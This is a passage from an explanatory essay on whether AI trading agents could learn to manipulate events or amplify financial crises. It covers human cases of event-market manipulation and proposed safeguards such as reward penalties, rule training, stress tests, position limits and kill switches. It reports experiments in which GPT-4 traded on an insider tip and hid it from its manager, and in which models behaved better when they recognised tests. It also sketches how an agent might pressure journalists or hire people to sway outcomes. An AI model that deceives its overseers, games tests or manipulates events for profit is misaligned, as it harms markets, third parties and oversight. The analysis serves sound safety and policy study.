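A financial stake can also lead someone to cause an event. On 11 April 2017, three bombs exploded beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a German football club with publicly traded shares, injuring a player and a police officer. The bomber, whom the court named only as Sergei W., had bought put options on the club's shares that day. He stood to gain more than half a million euros from a severe fall in the share price, according to DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018). He left letters at the scene to make it look like an Islamist attack, but confessed that he had wanted the share price to fall. In November 2018, the court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

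Chambers, in *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber gets 14-year prison sentence*, cites prosecutors as saying he spent about €44,000 on the options, while Firstpost's *German man responsible for shrapnel bomb attack on Borussia Dortmund bus* puts the amount at €26,000. In either case, he hoped for more than ten times his stake.

The shares rose after the attack. He had controlled the event but misjudged how the market would react to it, a risk that a holder of event contracts doesn't face. He had been working on the plan since October 2016 but had never tested his theory about share prices. A Q-learning agent that had tried the same thing would have learned from the loss not to repeat it.

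### Bettors who tried to change the result

George Santos, a former member of Congress, came closest to meeting all three conditions. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) describes the CFTC's findings. On 12 February 2026, Santos began buying contracts that would pay if he attended the president's State of the Union address on 24 February. Early on 22 February, he asked his followers on X what suit he should wear to the speech. The contracts' price rose sharply within hours, and he sold them all at a profit.

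The next day he posted that his journey had become "a nightmare", and the price fell. He then released a video insisting he would be there, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes later he began buying contracts that would pay if he stayed away. On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching from an airport, and sold those contracts at a profit too.

The case against George Santos was the CFTC's first manipulation case in a prediction market. The regulator couldn't easily have charged him with insider trading, because the undisclosed information was about his own plans. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) notes that the CFTC described the event as one Santos "controlled". He gave up about $17,500 in profit, paid the same amount as a penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban. PoliticsNY's *Ex-Rep. George Santos to pay $35K to settle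 illegal trading probe* (2026) reports that he admitted none of the findings. Leaving aside the ban, taking back the profit and adding an equal penalty makes such a scheme unprofitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is above one half.

Kalshi has a stricter rule that bars people with any influence over an event from trading on it, even if they never use that influence. Kalshi has fined and suspended a candidate for governor of California and a Senate candidate in Virginia for trading on their own campaigns.

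Other bettors seem to have manipulated the record of an event rather than the event itself. Polymarket settled its contracts on the temperature in Paris with readings from a single sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On 15 April 2026 the sensor recorded a brief spike that no other station in the area picked up, and someone who had bet $119 on a warm day made $21,398. Each contract cost about half a cent, so raising the chance of winning by one percentage point was worth about $215, more than the whole stake. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size and that local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that total betting on the disputed contracts was more than double the usual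 amount. The French weather service filed a complaint about tampering, but as of that April nobody had established who, if anyone, had heated the sensor. Polymarket switched to readings from another airport.

In November 2025, traders had put $1.3 million into a Polymarket market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. Some bets on a Russian capture offered profits of up to 33,000 per cent. Polymarket relied on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported that someone at the institute edited the map shortly before the market settled to show a Russian advance that had not happened, and that the edit later disappeared. The institute confirmed that the edit was unauthorised but said nothing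 about a motive. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the institute then removed a researcher's name from its website.

Lawmakers, armed forces and newspapers use the same map, so a false advance could mislead people who have never placed a bet.

The motive is clearer in the case of Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent in Israel. On 10 March 2026 he reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the rules an intercepted missile didn't count. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) describes how bettors pressed him to write that the missile had been intercepted. He first received a polite email asking for a correction, and then others. Next came a forged screenshot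 of a reply he had never written, and a colleague was offered a share of the winnings for persuading him. Finally, a man who said he stood to lose $900,000 threatened Fabian's life and listed details about his family. Fabian didn't change the report. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz told Responsible Statecraft that a bettor might also pay someone to start or escalate fighting. Lorenz was making an argument about incentives, and none of these bettors did this.

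### Could a learning agent do the same?

None of the studies, regulatory findings and news reports described here documents a trading agent that learned to cause a political shock. Where the origin is known, people caused the events or applied the pressure. The closest experiment, Byrd's, concerned posts about shares in a simulator. Whether an agent could learn to cause a political shock is therefore open to argument, but there are good reasons to think it would rarely learn to do so through trial and error alone.

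Delay reduces how much a gain counts for Byrd's agent, which used a discount factor of 0.99 and acted every 30 seconds. At the start of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, a gain due at the end of the day counts for about 1/2,500 of its value, and most political events take far longer than a day to unfold.

Event contracts weaken this objection, though. The market reprices them continually, so an agent rewarded for changes in its portfolio's value can get its reward as soon as the price moves, even if the event is far off. The price of the contract on Santos's attendance jumped within hours of his first post, two days before the speech, and he sold at once.

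Getting enough repetition to learn from is a harder problem, and the earlier objection about rare crashes applies more strongly here. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and some action raises the chance of the event from 50 to 55 per cent. Judging by final outcomes, an agent would need about 800 trials with the action and 800 without it to detect the difference at two standard errors. National elections would take thousands of years to supply that many trials, while daily contracts on the temperature in a hundred cities would supply 800 in eight days. Large effects are also much easier to detect. If tampering with a sensor made a contract priced at half a cent pay out half the time, a few attempts would be enough. Trial and error is therefore more likely to find ways of corrupting small, frequent markets than ways of bringing down a government.

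An agent also needs the means to influence news or events. In Byrd's earlier spoofing study, the agent didn't spoof when it lacked the necessary order types, and an agent that can only buy and sell can't email a journalist. But its trades can influence what people believe, because news outlets and the public treat prices as forecasts. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) mentions reported attempts to use large positions to influence how people saw election results and what they expected of wars. An agent limited to ordinary orders could learn to do this if the change in belief then raised the price further.

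Access to the web and to messaging would remove much of this limit. Nearly everything the bettors did to Fabian took only email, messaging apps and a doctored image. Interfering with the Paris sensor would have required someone on site, but an agent with a payment account could hire a person. A message that raises the chance of the event by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10 to a trader holding 10,000 contracts. Writing it costs a language-model agent a tiny fraction of that, so the agent could send thousands, even though most would have no effect.

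A language model may not need repeated trials to learn such a scheme either. Its training data includes descriptions of pump-and-dump schemes and forged letters, so it could plan something similar from those, as the Dortmund bomber planned an attack he had never tried. In the experiment that Danielsson and Uthemann recount, the model traded on a private tip and then lied to its overseers without having learned to do so through thousands of rewarded trials. Developers train most such models to refuse to make threats or forge documents, which should block the worst of what Fabian went through. But the campaign began with a polite request to correct an article, which a model is less likely to refuse to write. An agent could make that request without lying if biased reasoning had led it to conclude that the article was wrong.

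Other people would also adapt. Byrd's sentiment trader kept following its feed no matter how much it lost, and he suggests replacing it with one that learns when to ignore posts. In the real cases, the White House denied the tariff report within half an hour, Polymarket changed its sensor, and Fabian called the police. Each response makes the same trick less profitable the next time, and a method could stop working before an agent that learns slowly had enough examples to rely on it.

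The amount bet on most event contracts also limits the danger, since a trader can't win more than others have bet. The Myrnohrad market held $1.3 million, which may be enough to tempt a mapmaker but is small compared with the cost of moving an army. Currency, bond and share markets have no such limit. In those markets, however, an agent has to predict how prices will react as well as change the event, and the Dortmund bomber misjudged how prices would react.

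## How far AI agents trade today, and the safeguards proposed

Bank of England officials have repeatedly warned that AI trading agents could make a crisis worse, but by late 2026 few financial firms let an AI agent trade without a person's approval. The warnings cover two dangers, and a safeguard against one may do little about the other.

### Agents that act alike and agents that profit from stress

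The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, of which Hall is a member, looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Committee warned that firms using the same few models or data sets could build up similar positions, and would then all try to sell at once in a crisis. Each firm might manage its own risks well and still add to the fall in prices, because no firm accounts for the combined effect of everyone's sales.

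The Committee also said that models trading with more autonomy might in future learn that periods of stress give them more chances to profit, and then act to make such periods more likely. It added that this could happen without the manager intending it or knowing about it. The document's summary mentions only the danger of similar positions.

Whether an agent loses or makes money in a crash affects which remedies will work. The owner of an agent that loses money shares the regulator's interest in avoiding a crash and should welcome better information about how crowded a trade has become, but an agent that makes money could use the same information to time its sales.

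MPs on the Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in April 2026 in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank was already planning tests of how AI agents might affect trading, focusing on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

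In a speech that June, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden said that agents responding to the same triggers could make prices swing more widely in a crisis, especially if their objectives drifted from their original goals or from those of public policy. A badly chosen goal can be a problem even without drift, because an agent told only to maximise profit can favour a crash.

In November, Hall warned more broadly that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Of these risks, collusion is closest to the problem of incentives, since the agents profit from it.

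Two weeks later the Committee published the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which cites recent incidents as further evidence that single agents and groups of interacting agents are hard to align and control. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Committee's concern that agents could move deposits and investments so quickly that firms and regulators would have little time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended.

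The same *Financial Stability Report* gives a current example of traders acting alike. Hedge funds had borrowed heavily to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, and their selling appeared to have contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. The Committee did not attribute this to AI agents. Herding has a long record in real markets, from the portfolio insurers of 1987 onwards, but the evidence that AI agents can learn to cause market stress comes from simulations and argument.

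### What firms let agents do

In October 2026 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents, and a firm could report several levels of autonomy.

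| What the firm lets its agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act with some independence, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms, and the figure doesn't show whether either uses its agents to trade. At most 9 per cent of firms used agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades or making payments, or planned to in the next year. The most common agents wrote code or helped with office work.

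Four of the largest trading firms, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

Traders have commercial reasons to be cautious about AI. The Bank asked high-frequency firms and hedge funds about AI for its April 2025 document and found that no single technique generally outperformed the others or the firms' older methods. Predicting a price is a clear goal, and the busiest markets provide plenty of past data for it. A program that also decides when and how much to trade, and how to react to rivals, needs far more data and may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions. Risk managers might not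 understand why it held a losing position.

In 2024 Hall cited a similar finding from the Dutch regulator. The trading firms it surveyed used machine learning widely, but mostly simple statistical models that predict prices from the order book and recent trends. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might be promising in future. In October 2025 Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, as Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

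These findings are good evidence that a crisis caused by learning agents was unlikely in 2025 and 2026, at least in Britain. They are weaker evidence about how much trading is automatic, because firms reported on themselves, about half of those that responded skipped the detailed questions, and a firm may not count an ordinary trading program as an "AI agent". The programs that sold in 2010 needed neither a language model nor human approval for each order.

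The share of firms using agents is also a poor measure of the agents' influence, because one large firm with a learning agent could matter more than fifty small ones. Retail investors may adopt agents faster than banks do, as the nearly 100,000 agent accounts at Robinhood suggest. Each account is probably too small to move a market, but thousands of them running on the same few language models could sell at the same time.

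Firms' reliance on outside suppliers makes that more plausible. Third parties supplied 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms in the British survey classed as highly material, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. Only 24 per cent of firms said they deeply understood the third-party systems they used, 凤凰网 reports, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

### Charging the agent for harm

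A safeguard can remove an agent's gain from a worse shock, its influence over the shock, or its feedback about the shock. Removing any of these can stop a reward for profit from encouraging the agent to make the shock worse. But an agent can also make a crash worse by accident, which requires only influence, so removing the gain will not prevent it.

Breeden has suggested studying whether agents' objectives could include the goals of public policy. The simplest way to do this is to subtract a charge from the agent's reward whenever a crash happens. In the earlier worked example, a charge above 51 per crash made selling into a thin market unprofitable.

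An agent that learns by trial and error needs a much larger charge, because crashes are rare. At a charge of 60, selling is worse than not selling by only 0.18 a day. To detect that difference at two standard errors, an agent would have to try each strategy for about 8,000 days, or some 32 years of trading. At a charge of 200, the difference is 2.98 a day, and about 170 days of each would be enough. A high charge costs the firm no money if it exists only in the training reward.

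Charging the agent for each sale would teach it not to sell even faster, because it would pay every time. Selling adds 1.02 to its average daily profit, so a charge slightly above that would remove the incentive even before a crash. But if a regulator charged everyone who sold into a thin market, a pension fund that needed cash would also have to pay.

Competition also discourages firms from adding the charge, because a firm that does so gives up 1.02 a day and investors may move their money to a rival that doesn't. Firms are unlikely to adopt an effective charge unless a regulator requires it, and the regulator would have to inspect the reward in each firm's program to check that it had complied. The charge also covers only the harms that someone thought to list.

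### Teaching agents the rules

Hall proposes training agents on the rule books of regulators and exchanges. He takes the idea from a 2022 method by the AI company Anthropic, in which a language model checks its own answers against a written list of principles and learns from the corrections. An agent trained this way could still influence a crash and profit from it, but its training would discourage forbidden trades even when they would make money.

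Writing a rule into the agent's instructions takes less work than training, but one experiment suggests that it isn't enough. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, manage a simulated portfolio. It was told that the company was doing badly and needed better results. It then received a tip about an unannounced merger, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. The model usually traded on the tip, and usually hid the reason when it reported to its manager.

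When the researchers explicitly told the model that insider trading was forbidden, it made the trade much less often, but it did not stop entirely. It also made the trade less often when they removed the pressure to perform. The experiment used one invented situation and a model that is now several generations old, so its exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. But a real trading firm would put its agent under much the same pressure every day.

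Newer models do better when developers train them on the rules as well as stating them. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about rules against deception before it acted. Across 26 sets of tests, the share of cases in which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. That supports Hall's proposal, although the tests ranged well beyond trading. At that rate, an agent that faced a thousand such situations a day would still secretly break rules or withhold information in about four of them.

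The models also often recognised that they were being tested, and behaved better when they did, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. Hall had anticipated this problem and said firms would need to check that an agent valued obeying the rules and wasn't just trying to avoid getting caught. He also warned that a neural network can forget what it learned earlier as it learns new things, so managers would have to keep repeating the training, and update it whenever they found a gap between the model's behaviour and the rules' purpose.

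A Q-learning agent can't read a rule book, so someone has to turn each rule into a number that changes the agent's reward or its choices, as Byrd did with his spoofing detector. Many destabilising trades are also legal, so an agent that follows every rule could still learn to sell when selling does the market most harm. Market rules forbid misleading orders, but a trader may generally sell a falling asset that it owns, even if it expects the sale to frighten others.

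### Testing agents in a market that responds

Hall wants stress tests to examine how a trading agent behaves, and in particular to search for any hidden tendency to amplify a shock. Stress tests usually check whether a firm would survive a crisis. He proposes testing agents alongside other agents in simulated markets, using scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, and repeating the tests as the agents change.

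A firm could base such a test on the worked example by training one copy of its agent in a simulated market where its sales make a crash more likely, and another copy in a market where they don't. If only the first copy learns to sell into a weak market, it is selling because its sales make a crash more likely. A single test on old price records would not reveal this motive.

Testing an agent in a simulation doesn't remove gain, influence or feedback, so it protects the market only if somebody acts on the result. The result also depends on which other agents trade in the simulation. A firm can't include its rivals' secret programs, so it may end up testing its agent against copies of the same agent. A regulator could ask several firms to submit their programs to a shared simulation, but they would be reluctant to hand over profitable strategies.

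The Bank is working on Project Logos with the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The project puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden said it aims to find out which features of an agent's design could make it herd, and that it could also test possible safeguards. Business Quarter reported that in late November 2026 the Bank was still using the project to study how autonomous trading might affect markets.

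Project Logos should be most useful for studying the danger of agents acting alike. The Federal Reserve's experiment had already shown that a small change in instructions can make language models herd. A search for agents that profit from stress would also have to let them hold bets that pay off in a crash, move prices with their own trades and learn from the results.

Many firms do not yet do the simpler checks. In the British survey, 94 per cent of firms had a firm-wide policy or set of principles for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for leaks.

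A firm can keep its test results valid for longer by stopping the agent from learning once it begins to trade. Hall describes an approach that he understood some firms were already using, in which deep learning finds a promising trading signal and people then write it into a simpler, more predictable program. The live program gets no feedback, so it can't learn from trading that its own sales are profitable. However, the firm gives up some ability to adapt. If the signal came from a simulator that responds to trades, it may also already include the harmful strategy. Fixed programs can still amplify a crash by accident, as the portfolio insurers' programs did.

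### Limiting positions

Limiting the size of an agent's bet reduces the agent's gain. In the worked example, selling into the thin market costs 1 regardless of the bet's size and raises the average profit from a bet of size k by 2.02k, so selling is worthwhile only if k is above 0.495. A limit that cut the original bet by slightly more than half would remove the incentive without anyone having to detect the harmful trade or estimate the damage.

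Limits on borrowing have a similar effect and also help with accidental crashes, since a trader with less debt has less need to sell after a loss. The Committee noted in April 2025 that it might have to adjust its work on borrowing by hedge funds and similar firms if AI led those firms to trade more alike.

Several agents can together evade a limit that applies to each one separately. Selling would be unprofitable for either of two agents with bets of size 0.4, but together they hold 0.8 and would gain 1.62 from a sale that costs 1. If they learned to share the cost, as the planning agents in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation learned to build a bubble together, the limit would fail. An agent can also place its bet in another market, as Shearer and Rauterberg's manipulator did with a benchmark. An effective limit would have to count all of a firm's holdings, in every market, that pay off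 in the same event.

Limits can also block useful trades. A strict limit on futures would have stopped the mutual fund company in the 2010 crash from hedging its shares. Speculators who buy when prices have fallen too far also need room to take large positions.

Hall also recommends strict stop-loss limits, which force an agent to close a position once it has lost a set amount. These protect the firm and limit the damage one faulty agent can do. But closing a losing position in a falling market usually means selling, so if many agents have similar limits, their selling can make a crash worse. Regulators could reduce this risk by encouraging firms to set their limits at different levels, though each firm would still prefer to sell before the others.

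### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker pauses trading across a market after a large price change. The pause gives other people time to buy, which reduces an agent's influence on the size of a shock but doesn't prevent the shock. The best evidence for circuit breakers is the five-second pause in E-mini futures in May 2010, because the price began to recover as soon as trading resumed.

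A circuit breaker can also reduce the agent's gain from a crash. In the worked example, selling into the thin market is worthwhile only if the bet pays more than 49 in a crash. If a pause brought in enough buyers to keep the payoff below that, the agent would have no reason to sell. But if prices keep falling after the pause, as they did when futures trading resumed in Chicago on 20 October 1987, the agent collects the full payoff a little later.

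Traders who know what price fall will trigger a circuit breaker may hurry to sell before it closes the market. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on its first day, and again three days later within half an hour of the opening. The regulator then suspended the system and said that investors had rushed to sell as prices neared the limit. A learning agent that had bet on a fall could exploit that rush by pushing the price close to the limit, so that frightened investors would sell and push it down further.

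A kill switch stops a single agent. Breeden has raised a version that would limit or stop trading across the market when AI models malfunction. Hall considers a kill switch essential, along with human oversight, because no amount of training can make an agent fully predictable. A switch works without anyone first having to determine whether the agent has the wrong goal or a faulty model.

It works only if somebody notices the problem in time. The Citigroup desk's sale was over in 18 seconds. In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program, which cost it more than $400 million. An automatic switch would be faster, but it has to detect harm from a pattern of trades, and an agent that amplifies a crash may look like any other seller. Breeden doubts that firms can rely on a person to approve every action an agent takes.

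Switching off many agents at once can be harmful too. If the agents are market makers, their orders to buy disappear, as happened with some shares in the 2010 crash.

### Slower trades or more varied views

If agents might all sell together, a regulator could make them trade more gradually or encourage variety in their assessments of the market. To compare the two approaches, suppose that 100 wealth-management programs each decide whether to buy or sell $10 million of the same fund, and that selling $1 billion at once lowers the fund's price by 10 per cent.

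If all 100 programs sell on the same day, the price drops by 10 per cent. If each program instead spreads its sales evenly over ten days, and half of the effect on the price fades each day as new buyers arrive, the price never falls by more than about 2 per cent. In this case, slower trading also benefits the programs' owners, because they sell at better prices.

A rule that makes the programs wait before selling helps much less when the fall in price doesn't fade. If the programs have detected a problem with the fund, or if other investors see the early sales and join in, the price still ends up at least 10 per cent lower. Each program then has a reason to break the rule and sell before the others, as investors do in a run.

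Varied views reduce the total amount that the programs want to sell. The result depends on ρ, the correlation between any two programs' decisions. If buying and selling are equally likely, the typical size of their combined trade (one standard deviation) is

$1 billion × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/100)

| Correlation between programs | Typical combined trade | Effect on price if all at once | Effect on price if spread over ten days |
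|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $896 million | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | $456 million | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| 0 | $100 million | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that half the effect fades each day. In this example, spreading the trades reduces the price movement by four-fifths, while cutting the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces it by about half. But the benefit of varied views doesn't depend on new buyers arriving, so it should be more reliable in a crisis. Varied views protect least against news so bad that every sensible program reaches the same conclusion.

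Slower trading is also easier to enforce than variety. A regulator can measure how fast a program sells, but can't easily order a firm to trade differently from its competitors. Hall thinks markets are varied partly because human traders have limited minds and notice different things. He expects more capable programs to converge on the best approach, since investors would have no reason to fund a worse one for the sake of variety, but he allows that programs trained on different data or for different time horizons might stay different. The Bank of England also notes a suggestion from the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, that AI could help investment managers tailor portfolios to each client, which would make holdings less alike.

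Neither approach removes the incentive of an agent that profits from a crash. If other programs sell slowly, that agent has more time to trade ahead of them. More varied views should help somewhat, because other traders may not all sell after it does.

### Automatic crisis support

Central banks usually decide how to respond to a crisis after it has begun. In September 2022, the Bank of England rescued the British government bond market five days after the tax-cutting budget that set off the selling. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that such decisions could come too late if AI systems can start a run within minutes. They propose that central banks set up facilities in advance, with published rules that automatically trigger lending or purchases once stress reaches a certain level.

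Such a facility can prevent a run as well as limit the damage. In Anand and colleagues' fund model, at a strength of 0.6, staying was worth only 0.79 if the 29 other active investors withdrew, because every 1 paid out used up 1.25 of assets. If a central bank promised to buy the assets on terms that cut that to 1.1, staying would be worth 1.03 even if all the others left, compared with 1 for leaving. No investor who understood the promise would then run, and the central bank might never have to buy anything.

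If everyone knows the central bank will prevent a collapse, an agent can't profit from causing a run. Each agent also has less reason to worry about what the others will do, which makes agents less likely to act alike. Of the safeguards considered here, this commitment most directly addresses strategic complementarity.

The central bank could lose public money if the rule makes it buy the wrong assets. If the fund's strength were 0.4, investors would be right to leave, and the central bank would pay 1 for assets worth 0.88 on average. An automatic rule leaves little time to distinguish a sound fund in a panic from a failing one. Fund managers may also take more risk if they know that the central bank stands ready to buy. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that a badly designed facility would encourage such risk-taking, but argue that a good one would rarely have to pay out, because its existence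 would prevent the worst outcomes.

Investors also have to believe and understand the promise. Anand and colleagues' Q-learning investors would probably have withdrawn anyway, because a better price for the fund's assets wouldn't have corrected their mistaken estimates. The central bank would then have had to buy the assets.

Sterling's floor in 1992 worked much like an automatic facility, and it broke when traders doubted the promise to defend it. The Bank of England was buying pounds with foreign currency, which it could run out of. A central bank that supports assets in its own currency can't run out of money that way, but if elected politicians can withdraw its authority to buy, a trader can still bet on whether they will.
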